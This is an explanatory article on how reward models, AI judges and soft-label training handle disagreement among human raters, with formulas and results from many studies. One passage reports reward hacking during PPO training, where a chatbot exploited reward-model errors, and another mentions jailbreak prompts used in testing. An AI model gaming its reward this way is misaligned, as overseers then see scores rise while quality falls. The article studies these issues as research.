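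All the models score about the same on accuracy, measured here as how often the model favoured the response that an individual rater chose. A developer who checks only accuracy therefore wouldn't notice that a reward model treats contested and uncontested pairs alike.

Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, and another reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with accuracy close to that of the ordinary models. These improvements are useful, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time.

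Even with a perfect single score, two responses would get equal rewards both when no rater has a preference and when half the raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, so we couldn't tell these cases apart from the scores.

### AI judges pick a winner anyway

Zhang and colleagues also tested an AI judge. They gave a language model the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and recorded how often it named a winner instead of declaring a tie.

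| Human raters' votes | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was fairly good at recognising when two responses were equally good, at least in MultiPref. But when raters strongly disagreed, it named a winner at least as often as when they agreed.

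When raters disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Between two refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) over those that plainly said the model could not comply (22% wins, 71% losses). If a company decides that its model should refuse whenever some users would object, the model could therefore lose points for applying that policy consistently.

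The judge may be similarly biased against responses that ask for clarification. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked what the user meant. If the traveller didn't name the airport, a chatbot that asked which one would probably score lower than one that listed the options for several airports. This is weaker evidence of bias than the results on refusals, because the researchers had no human ratings of these responses, and people may also prefer an answer over a clarifying question.

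The researchers propose removing divisive prompts from benchmarks. They used one of their spread-predicting reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, and checked them by hand. For 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge always scored the compliant response higher. Eight others were underspecified. Removing such prompts makes a benchmark fairer to cautious chatbots, but the benchmark no longer tests how chatbots handle requests that divide people.

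Later work gives a mixed picture of AI judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* finds that judges often seem to match humans on contested items, but that humans do better overall on all three of its benchmarks once the comparison is fair. But *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) finds that models were less certain on questions about court opinions and dissents where three human raters agreed less. Those models could answer "hard to say", which gave them an explicit way to express doubt about a single question, whereas a judge that compares two chatbot replies can only declare a tie.

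## Does training on soft labels help?

Soft labels usually make a model better at predicting how people will divide over an item. They help less with picking a single right answer, and there is little evidence that they improve a chatbot's replies. Most of the experiments used images or short texts that raters sorted into categories, and none trained a model on plausibility judgments. The two main experiments on preference pairs took their soft labels from AI scores or Reddit votes instead of panels of raters.

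### The loss, and how it differs from label smoothing

Suppose three of five raters find the tram reply sensible. If q is the probability that a model gives to "sensible", training on the soft label minimises

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.6. With the hard label "sensible", the loss is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. For any number of categories, the soft-label loss is

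−Σ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ is the share of raters who chose category k and qₖ is the model's probability for it.

Label smoothing also moves some probability away from the chosen label, but it moves the same amount for every item. With 10% smoothing and two categories, "sensible" gets 0.95 and "not sensible" gets 0.05, whether the raters voted five to none or three to two. This can keep a model from becoming overconfident, but the model doesn't learn from it which items people disagree about.

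The difference is easier to see with more categories. When 50 people sorted a blurry picture of a deer into one of ten categories, 33 chose "dog", 13 chose "deer" and 4 chose "horse", which gives a soft label of 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08. Smoothing the official label by 10% would give "deer" 0.91 and each other category 0.01, so "dog" would be no more likely than "truck". The soft label contains more information, but it also trains the model to answer "dog", which is wrong.

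### Training on every vote

A developer can get the same result without calculating any shares, by copying each item once per vote and training on the copies with hard labels. For the tram reply, the five copies add up to −3 log q − 2 log(1 − q), or five times the soft-label loss. In general, if nₖ of n raters chose category k,

−Σ nₖ log qₖ = n × (−Σ pₖ log qₖ).

Both methods therefore have the same best answer for each item. They differ only if panels vary in size, because an item with ten votes then counts twice as much as an item with five. Dividing each copy's loss by the number of votes on that item removes this difference.

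Another option is to draw one vote per item at random on each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that this also has the same expected loss. Individual training steps are noisier, and the extra variance is 1 − Σ pₖ², which is 0.48 for a three-to-two vote and zero for a unanimous one.

Training a reward model on every vote is in effect training it on soft labels. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models this way, and the resulting reward gaps still couldn't be used to detect split votes.

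Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that best fits a share p is log(p / (1 − p)). A 60% share gives a gap of 0.41 and a 90% share gives 2.20. With a hard label, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best, even for pairs that split three to two. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and the same parameters have to fit other pairs.

Soft labels from small panels still miss some disagreement. If 90% of people prefer a response, all five raters on a panel will prefer it 59% of the time, and the soft label will then be 1, the same as a hard label.

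### Evidence from images and text

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They had people sort 10,000 small images into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. They then trained eight kinds of neural network on either the official labels or soft labels from these judgments, and averaged the results.

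| Test images | Accuracy, official labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, official labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Very different, such as zebras to be labelled "horse" | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The loss here measures how little probability a network gave to the correct category. It fell much more than the errors did, mainly because networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

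Peterson and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from people's judgments of each image or from softening labels in general. They gave every image in a category the same average soft label, so every cat image had the same small probability of being a dog. Networks fine-tuned on these labels matched people's answers better than networks fine-tuned on official labels, but not as well as networks fine-tuned on each image's own votes.

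Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used the same judgments to compare soft labels directly with majority votes and label smoothing. They trained each model on 8,000 of the images and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Training target | Accuracy | Loss against human vote shares | Correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.63 | 0.21 |
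| Soft label | 86.9% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| One random vote per pass | 87.0% | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Soft labels raised accuracy by about one percentage point, roughly as much as accuracy varied from run to run. The improvement in matching people's vote shares was much larger. Label smoothing achieved less than half of that improvement, and its models were worse than the majority-vote models at telling contested images from easy ones.

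Soft labels made from only five simulated votes per image still gave a lower loss (0.59) than majority labels based on all the votes (0.73). Training on one of the five votes, drawn at random on each pass, lowered the loss slightly further, to 0.56, but that comparison rests on only five runs.

These images had known right answers, and people disagreed about them largely because they were hard to make out. Results for text are less clear-cut. In *Beyond Black & White* (2021), Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues trained models to predict both the accepted label and the soft label at once. The paper reports that predicting the soft label as well reduced overfitting and significantly improved performance, because it lowered the penalty for mistakes on ambiguous items. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found only a slight advantage for soft labels on subjective text, and cautions that three to five raters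 per item may be too few to learn how a crowd would answer.

*Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), helps explain the mixed results. Training directly on soft labels worked best on large datasets with many judgments per item from good raters, where it beat even training on expert-approved labels. On other datasets, combining the two kinds of label generally gave the best accuracy. The ranking of methods also depended heavily on how researchers measured success.

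### A perfect forecast that counts as miscalibrated

Expected calibration error, the usual test of whether a model is calibrated, is unreliable when people disagree. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The test groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

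Suppose a model correctly predicts, for each of 100 replies, that 60% of people find it sensible. If the majority's answer counts as correct, the model is right all 100 times but with 60% confidence, so its calibration error is 40 points. To remove the error, it would have to predict that everyone finds each reply sensible.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on the part of ChaosNLI where 100 people judged whether a statement follows from an image caption. They compared the exact vote shares with the predictions of RoBERTa, an older language model. They also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's confidence on all items by the same factor.

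| Predictions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Distance from human vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact vote shares | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The perfect forecast scores worst of the three by the usual measure. Temperature scaling nearly eliminates the calibration error but leaves the model almost as far from people's actual answers as before. The problem would be smaller on an ordinary dataset, because earlier raters had disagreed on these items.

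Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares item by item. The last column does this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model assigns 80% to one of two categories and 60% of people vote for it, the distance is 0.2. Baan and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model ranks the categories in the same order as people do, and whether its uncertainty matches theirs. All three comparisons need many votes per item, at least for a test set.

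### The 2025 shared task

The third edition of the Learning with Disagreements competition dropped majority labels from its scoring altogether (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Fifteen teams submitted predictions for at least one of four datasets.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
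| Irony | Whether a social media reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | About 5 |
| Paraphrase | Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | The same 4 |
| Inference | Whether a statement follows from a text | 500 | The same 4 |

Teams predicted the soft label for each item in one task and each rater's own answer in the other. For soft labels on irony and inference, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. For the two rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the ratings are on the scale. If half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, a prediction that everyone answers 3 has a Wasserstein distance of 2, because every rating is two points off. Predictions of individual answers are scored by the share that are wrong or, on the rating scales,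 by the average error as a fraction of the scale. Lower scores are better on all of these measures.

| Task | System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| Soft labels | DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| Soft labels | twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Soft labels | Same guess for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
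| Individual answers | Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Individual answers | DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| Individual answers | twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Individual answers | Same guess for every item | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks, DeMeVa second and twinhter third. All three predicted each rater's answer and then counted the predicted answers to get a soft label. The top two systems in the 2023 edition instead trained with a soft-label loss, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023).

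Opt-ICL's developers first trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, then fine-tuned it on each of the four. To predict a rater's answer, they put as many of that person's earlier answers as possible in the prompt. These answers greatly improved the results, while demographic details made almost no difference. The twinhter team trained a smaller model on pairs of a text and a rater, and did best on the two datasets where the same four people had judged every text.

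In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o ten of a rater's earlier answers, without any further training, and found that it often picked up the rater's habits. For example, one rater in the paraphrase data used 0 for unrelated questions where others used negative numbers, and so did the model. But the models often predicted unanimity on items that only looked simple. In one exchange, someone recalls a time when a rupee was a day's salary, and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half the raters called this ironic.

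Training directly on soft labels can still produce competitive results. The PromotionGo team entered only the irony soft-label task and trained on the vote shares without any information about raters. It scored 0.428, statistically tied with Opt-ICL for first place.

The irony scores also suggest there may be little room for improvement. With two categories, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that the predicted share of raters who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a constant guess. But most items had only about five raters. If 60% of people find a reply ironic, a prediction of exactly 60% would still differ from the share in a random panel of five by about 17 points on average. Part of the winners' remaining error is therefore noise in the votes, which a model could predict only by using information about the individual raters.

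Every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in its training data, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would predict new people's answers. Reward models have to make that kind of prediction when developers want to know what the public thinks.

### Soft labels for preference pairs

Two studies from 2024 applied soft labels to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as how much more likely it has become during training. For responses A and B, the reward gap is

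h = β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))],

where π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the starting model and β is a constant. If A is the preferred response, the DPO loss is −log sigmoid(h), the same as for an ordinary reward model. The obvious soft version, where p is the share who prefer A, is

−p log sigmoid(h) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−h).

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different formula. It replaces π(A) with a blend of both responses' probabilities, π(A)ᵖ × π(B)¹⁻ᵖ, and replaces π(B) with the reverse blend. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

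−log sigmoid((2p − 1) × h).

The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.2 for a 60% share and 0 for an even split. At the start of training, when h is zero, both soft formulas give a 60% pair the same gradient, a fifth the size of a hard label's. With the plain formula, the gradient for that pair falls to zero once h reaches 0.41. With geometric averaging it never quite reaches zero, so the model doesn't learn the size of the majority, though it does learn the majority's choice more slowly on contested pairs.

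The researchers trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, with each method. The table shows how often a judge preferred the small model's responses to those of the larger PaLM 2-L.

| Test | Hard labels | Plain soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful replies | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless replies | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
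| Plans for everyday activities | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Plain soft labels did worse than hard labels in three of the four tests. But the model trained on plain soft labels was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans would win. The researchers suggest that a model can fit people's preferences well and still write worse text, because it has to commit to one response when it writes. If they are right, plain soft labels may work better for a separate reward model, which only scores responses, than these win rates indicate, but the study didn't test this.

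PaLM 2-L, rather than people, supplied the labels and judged the results. It was shown both responses, and its relative probabilities for naming one or the other as better became the soft label. A label of 0.6 therefore reflects one model's uncertainty, not a split among raters. Because the same model did both jobs, the chatbot may simply have learned to match PaLM 2-L's preferences more closely.

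Vote-based preference optimization, which Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, introduced, does use human votes. It keeps the plain soft formula but estimates the share as

p = (votes for A + 1) / (total votes + 2).

Adding one vote to each side pulls the labels from small samples towards 50%. A five-to-none vote then gives a label of 0.86 instead of 1, so the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 1.79 instead of unlimited.

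The votes came from Reddit, where a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. One comment in favour of following a cheesecake recipe scored 101 and another scored 9, which gives a soft label of 0.91. Nobody had to choose between the two comments, and some users probably voted for both or saw only one, so 0.91 isn't really the share of people who would prefer the first.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with training on hard labels and with DPO with label smoothing. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's responses to those of its starting model, on prompts from outside the Reddit data. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

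| Training labels | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| 10% chance that the label is wrong | 51.6% | 35.0% |
| 30% chance that the label is wrong | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Soft labels from votes | 57.1% | 55.4% |

Training LLaMA on hard labels made it much worse than its starting point. Soft labels from votes improved on hard labels by 23 points, but label smoothing, which uses no information about the votes, accounts for 19 of those points. Most of the gain probably came from stopping the reward gap from growing without limit. For Pythia, label smoothing hurt performance, and soft labels from votes improved on hard labels by only about one point.

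The team also tested the method on a dataset where GPT-4 had scored each response from 1 to 10, and treated 2 to the power of the score as a number of votes. A response scored 8 has 256 votes and one scored 7 has 128, so a one-point difference becomes a soft label of about 0.67. The win rate on prompts from that dataset rose from 50.1% to 57.4%. On outside prompts, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 58.1% to 56.6%.

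### How much can five votes tell a reward model?

If 60% of people prefer response A, the share in a random panel of n raters has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

If 60% of raters would prefer A, the standard error of the observed share is 22 percentage points for five raters, 11 for twenty and 7 for fifty. A panel of five will split three to two in favour of A only 35% of the time and will be unanimous for A 8% of the time.

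These errors are less damaging to training than they look, because they tend to cancel out. Across many similar pairs, the soft labels will average 0.6, so the soft-label loss is on average the same as if the developer had known the true share. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs can therefore approach the right gap of 0.41. Majority votes don't average out this way. Five-person panels favour A on 68% of these pairs, so a reward model trained on their majority votes would learn a gap of about 0.77. For pairs with a 90% share, it would learn 4.75 instead of 2.20.

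The errors cancel only if the model generalises across pairs instead of memorising each one. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a sign of memorisation when they trained on one random vote per image. The loss against people's vote shares was 0.50 when they drew a new vote on every pass, but 0.67 when they kept the same vote for 50 passes. Developers who want to identify contested pairs also still need larger panels, because noisy shares are a poor guide to individual pairs.

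Collecting votes from more raters can't show how strongly people feel. A 60-to-40 vote gives the same soft label and the same reward gap whether the preferences on each side are slight or strong. Graded ratings would record the difference, but a reward model can only learn it if it outputs more than one number, such as a variance alongside the score.

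## How can a reward model represent disagreement?

Researchers have designed three kinds of reward model that output more than one number per response. One predicts a mean and a spread, another predicts a probability for each possible rating, and the third predicts the votes of several separate reward functions. All three can describe a divided panel of raters, but choices between pairs of responses often fit several descriptions of the panel equally well.

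The table shows what an ideal model of each kind would output for two replies that both average 3 out of 5 for sensibleness.

| Design | Everyone answers 3 | Half answer 1, half answer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 3 | 3 |
| Mean and spread | Mean 3, spread 0 | Mean 3, spread 2 |
| Probability for each rating | 100% on 3 | 50% on 1, 50% on 5 |
| Several reward functions | All give a middling score | Half give a low score, half a high one |

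### A mean and a spread

The first design treats people's opinions of a response as a bell curve and predicts its mean, r, and its standard deviation, s. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it for reward models as one form of distributional preference learning, their name for predicting a range of scores for each response. To predict a comparison, the model assumes that each response gets a random value from its own curve and that the higher value wins. The difference between two such values has a mean of r1 − r2 and a variance of s1² + s2², so the chance that raters choose response 1 is

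P = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with two small ones, one for the mean reward and one for its variance. They train it by minimising −log P for the chosen response, or the soft-label version of that loss.

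Suppose the reply recommending the last tram has a mean of 1, a reply recommending a taxi has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5. The model predicts that 92% of raters will choose the tram reply. If the tram reply has a spread of 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%. An ordinary reward model could predict 69% only by moving the two scores closer together.

### What comparisons leave open

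Adding 10 to both means leaves the 69% unchanged, because the formula uses only their difference. Doubling both means and both spreads also leaves it unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction double together. Fang and colleagues prove that this holds for any shift and any positive multiplier applied to all responses, so no number of votes can determine the true values. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the shift leaves the percentage unchanged, because the model's amount of random variation is fixed.

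A single shift and multiplier for the whole dataset would do little harm, because the tram reply would still have four times the taxi reply's spread and every ranking would stay the same. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the model fits the votes equally well if each prompt has its own shift and multiplier. The votes therefore can't show whether the tram reply divides people more than a reply about cheesecake does. The only link between prompts is that the network tends to treat similar texts alike.

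A more basic problem is that most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the raters' votes give one share from which to estimate four numbers, a mean and a spread for each response. A 69% share fits a gap of 1 between the means with the spreads above, but also a gap of 0.34 with both spreads at 0.5.

### Two thresholds

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to record whether each response clears two fixed quality thresholds, which they call anchors. If τ is a threshold, the chance that a response clears it is Φ((r − τ) / s). Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. With z1 and z2 for the inverse of Φ at the two probabilities, the solution is

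s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a reply clears them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50. Then z1 is about 0.99 and z2 is 0, so the spread is 2 / 0.99, or about 2, and the mean is about −1 + 2 × 0.99, or about 1. If the reply cleared the lower threshold with probability 0.98 instead, the mean would still be 1 but the spread would be about 1. One threshold isn't enough to determine both the mean and the spread, because a reply that clears −1 with probability 0.84 could have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, or a mean of 1 and a spread of 2.

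Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also put all the spreads on one scale. In training, each response is labeled "bad", "normal" or "good", depending on how many thresholds it clears. The model learns to predict these labels and the raters' choices at the same time.

In simulations with known means and spreads, the two-threshold model recovered both, while a model trained only on preferences did not. The simulated labels came from the same bell curves as the simulated votes. That was not true of the real data. Existing preference datasets rarely include such labels, so the researchers took theirs from a Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models, which scored each response on six criteria, including factual correctness and clarity. They then labelled the lowest quarter of scores "bad" and the highest quarter "good".

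If an AI judge gives each response one fixed label, the labels contain no information about how people's opinions vary. A reward model trained on them can learn a mean that matches the judge's standard, but the spread it learns mostly reflects how hard the judge's verdict is to predict from the text. Labels from several human raters per response would fit the theory better.

### Results on four datasets

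Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. None of these datasets measures plausibility, and PersonalLLM's ratings come from ten reward models rather than people. The researchers also discarded evenly split pairs, which removed some of the clearest disagreement.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which one response in each pair counts as correct. The reward models started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The last column gives the range over the three sources of threshold labels.

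| Training data | One score, soft labels | Mean and spread | Mean and spread with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

A spread alone lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. Thresholds usually raised accuracy, but the largest gain, on MultiPref, was over models that did worse than guessing. On a second benchmark, PPE-Preference, the best threshold model beat the single-score model by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. With an 8-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, thresholds raised RewardBench accuracy from 78.3% to between 80.7% and 83.1%, but they made almost no difference on HelpSteer2.

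The extra labels may explain much of the improvement. The Skywork model that supplied some of them scores 93.1% on RewardBench when used directly, so a small model that learns from it should improve even if the spreads it predicts are meaningless. The comparison did not include a single-score model trained on the same "bad", "normal" and "good" labels, which would have been a fairer test. Adding thresholds weakened the strong correlation between the predicted means and spreads. This makes the two numbers less redundant, but it doesn't show that the spreads match people's disagreement.

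The team then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small chatbot. In one test, the chatbot generated up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model picked the best. In another, the researchers trained the chatbot with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results of both tests.

Threshold models did best in both tests. During PPO training, the chatbot's scores stayed high with thresholds, but soon fell when its reward came from the mean-and-spread model without thresholds or from a single-score model trained on majority votes. The researchers attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which a chatbot exploits mistakes in the reward model. Choosing responses by a low point on the predicted curve, such as r − s, also worked better than choosing by the mean. Since UltraRM-13b gives one score per response,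 these tests measure one kind of quality and can't show whether the chatbot served people with minority views better.

### Could plausibility ratings supply the thresholds?

An absolute plausibility rating contains the kind of information that comparisons lack. This is an inference from the formulas, since Fang and colleagues did not use plausibility ratings. A five-point scale has four boundaries between ratings, and each one is a threshold. If 84% of raters give a reply at least 3 and 50% give it at least 4, a model can solve for the mean and the spread in units of the distance between those two boundaries. The formula is the same as in the mixed models that Taylor and colleagues recommend for ratings, but without the correction for each rater's habits.

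A yes-or-no question about whether a reply is sensible sets only one threshold, so the answers can't distinguish a mediocre reply from a divisive one. The "maybe" option in LaMDA's ratings could have added a second threshold, but Google counted only the yes votes.

Small panels still make the estimated spread unreliable. If 84% of people think a reply clears the lower threshold, all five members of a random panel will agree 42% of the time, and the formula will then give a spread of zero. The model would have to combine the ratings of many similar replies instead of solving for each reply separately.

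The ratings and comparisons must also measure the same quality, so a developer should ask raters which reply makes more sense, not which they prefer. With enough graded ratings, a developer could estimate the spread without comparisons, but comparisons could still help detect small differences.

### A probability for each rating

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't show that people form two camps. The second design instead predicts the probability of each of several fixed values. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the chance that response A beats response B is

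Σ p(i | A) × p(j | B), summed over all values i > j, plus half the chance of a tie.

Comparisons can show that raters are split into two groups over a response, but only if that response is compared with several others. Suppose half of people rate A at 1 and half at 5, while everyone rates B at 3. A then wins half its comparisons with B, as it would if everyone rated A at 3 too. But against a response C that everyone rates at 4, A still wins half the time if raters are split, and always loses if they all rate it at 3. A dataset with two responses per prompt rarely includes the comparison with C.

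In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) get the probabilities from a language model without adding layers. They prompt the model to rate a response and record the probability it assigns to each digit from 1 to 9 as the next word. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%, compute the chance that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one, and train the model to increase that chance. Ties count as failures, so training pushes the two responses' ratings apart.

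They also labelled responses as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to keep its ratings between 7 and 9 for good responses, 4 and 6 for normal ones, and 1 and 3 for bad ones. Like the two thresholds, these labels give the ratings an absolute meaning. For general chatbot data, AI models supplied most of the labels and people made simple corrections.

The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best earlier model in the comparison. The same language model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower on each benchmark, so the new design accounts for only part of that lead. The quality labels raised or lowered the average by less than one point, but they made the ratings easier to interpret by moving most good responses to between 7 and 9 and most bad ones to between 1 and 3.

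Chen and colleagues say that several peaks in the predicted ratings can represent disagreement among raters, but their training data recorded only one winner per pair. On such data, the loss is lowest when the chosen response's ratings all lie above the rejected one's, even if the raters disagreed. The experiments measured accuracy and calibration against accepted labels, which doesn't test whether the predicted ratings match those of a panel of raters. The final reward is also the average rating, so a response the model rates 1 or 9 with equal probability gets the same reward as one it always rates 5.

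### An early test on harmful prompts

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the first experiment with distributional preference learning, testing both designs on a known disagreement. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters were instructed to choose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model was not given the instruction for each comparison, so raters could choose a response that helped with something dangerous under one instruction and reject it under the other.

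The researchers then collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each one, the reward model scored a safe response and a harmful one. The researchers scored the new models' predictions by the mean and by the first percentile, the value that the response should exceed 99% of the time.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
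|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, scored by the first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

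Predicting a spread made the reward model safer only when the researchers used that spread to lower the scores of contested responses. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-spread model gave the harmful response a higher mean score than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the refusal scored higher at the first percentile.

The spreads also showed that the dataset mixed two instructions. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in value came from differences between responses' means rather than from the spread within each response. For the mean-and-spread model, this share was 89% with the helpfulness data, 77% with the harmlessness data and 53% with both.

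This is good evidence that the method can detect a large, systematic conflict. But the conflict came from two sets of instructions, a simpler pattern than people disagreeing for many different reasons. The researchers scored prepared responses without training a chatbot, and the jailbreaks are from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence of how safe current models are.

### A weakness of separate curves

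The mean-and-spread and category models both assume that people's opinions of two responses are unrelated. But the same person judges both, and someone who distrusts the tram will dislike every response that recommends it.

Suppose half of people rate the tram reply 10 out of 10 and a clumsier rewording 9, while the other half rate them 2 and 1. Everyone prefers the original. But if a model learns the correct distribution of ratings for each reply and treats the two as independent, it predicts that only 75% of people will prefer the original. To predict 100%, it would have to narrow the spread of ratings, which would understate how much people disagree about each reply. Chatbots often produce responses that resemble each other, so this conflict could be common in preference data.

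### Several reward functions that vote

The third design avoids this problem because each reward function scores both responses, as one person would. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward functions whose weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response. If 60% of people prefer A, for example, the functions that score A higher should have a total weight of 0.6.

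Exact agreement is rarely achievable, so the definition allows some error. If p is the share of people who prefer one response in a pair and q is the share of reward functions that score it higher, the set of functions is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

The researchers prove that 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared error to ε or less. Suppose k people are chosen at random, and each gets a reward function that matches their preferences. If a fraction p of the population prefers A in a given pair, the share of this panel that prefers A has a variance of p(1 − p) / k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over random panels is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one panel has an error no larger than that. However many people there are, 25 functions are enough to keep the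 typical error to 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), and eight can keep it below 18 points.

The theorem shows that a good set exists, but finding one is harder. Even with a single prompt and the exact vote shares, no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated set, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set step by step:

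1. They train one reward function to match the vote shares.
2. They subtract the current functions' vote shares from the raters' shares. If 60% of raters prefer A and the only function also prefers A, the difference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.
3. They train another function to fit these differences, which in this example pushes it towards B.
4. They recalculate all the weights to fit the raters' shares as closely as possible, then repeat from step 2.

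They trained eight functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Two to four functions were enough to match vote shares on new prompts better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off after about six. The functions also ranked new responses differently from one another.

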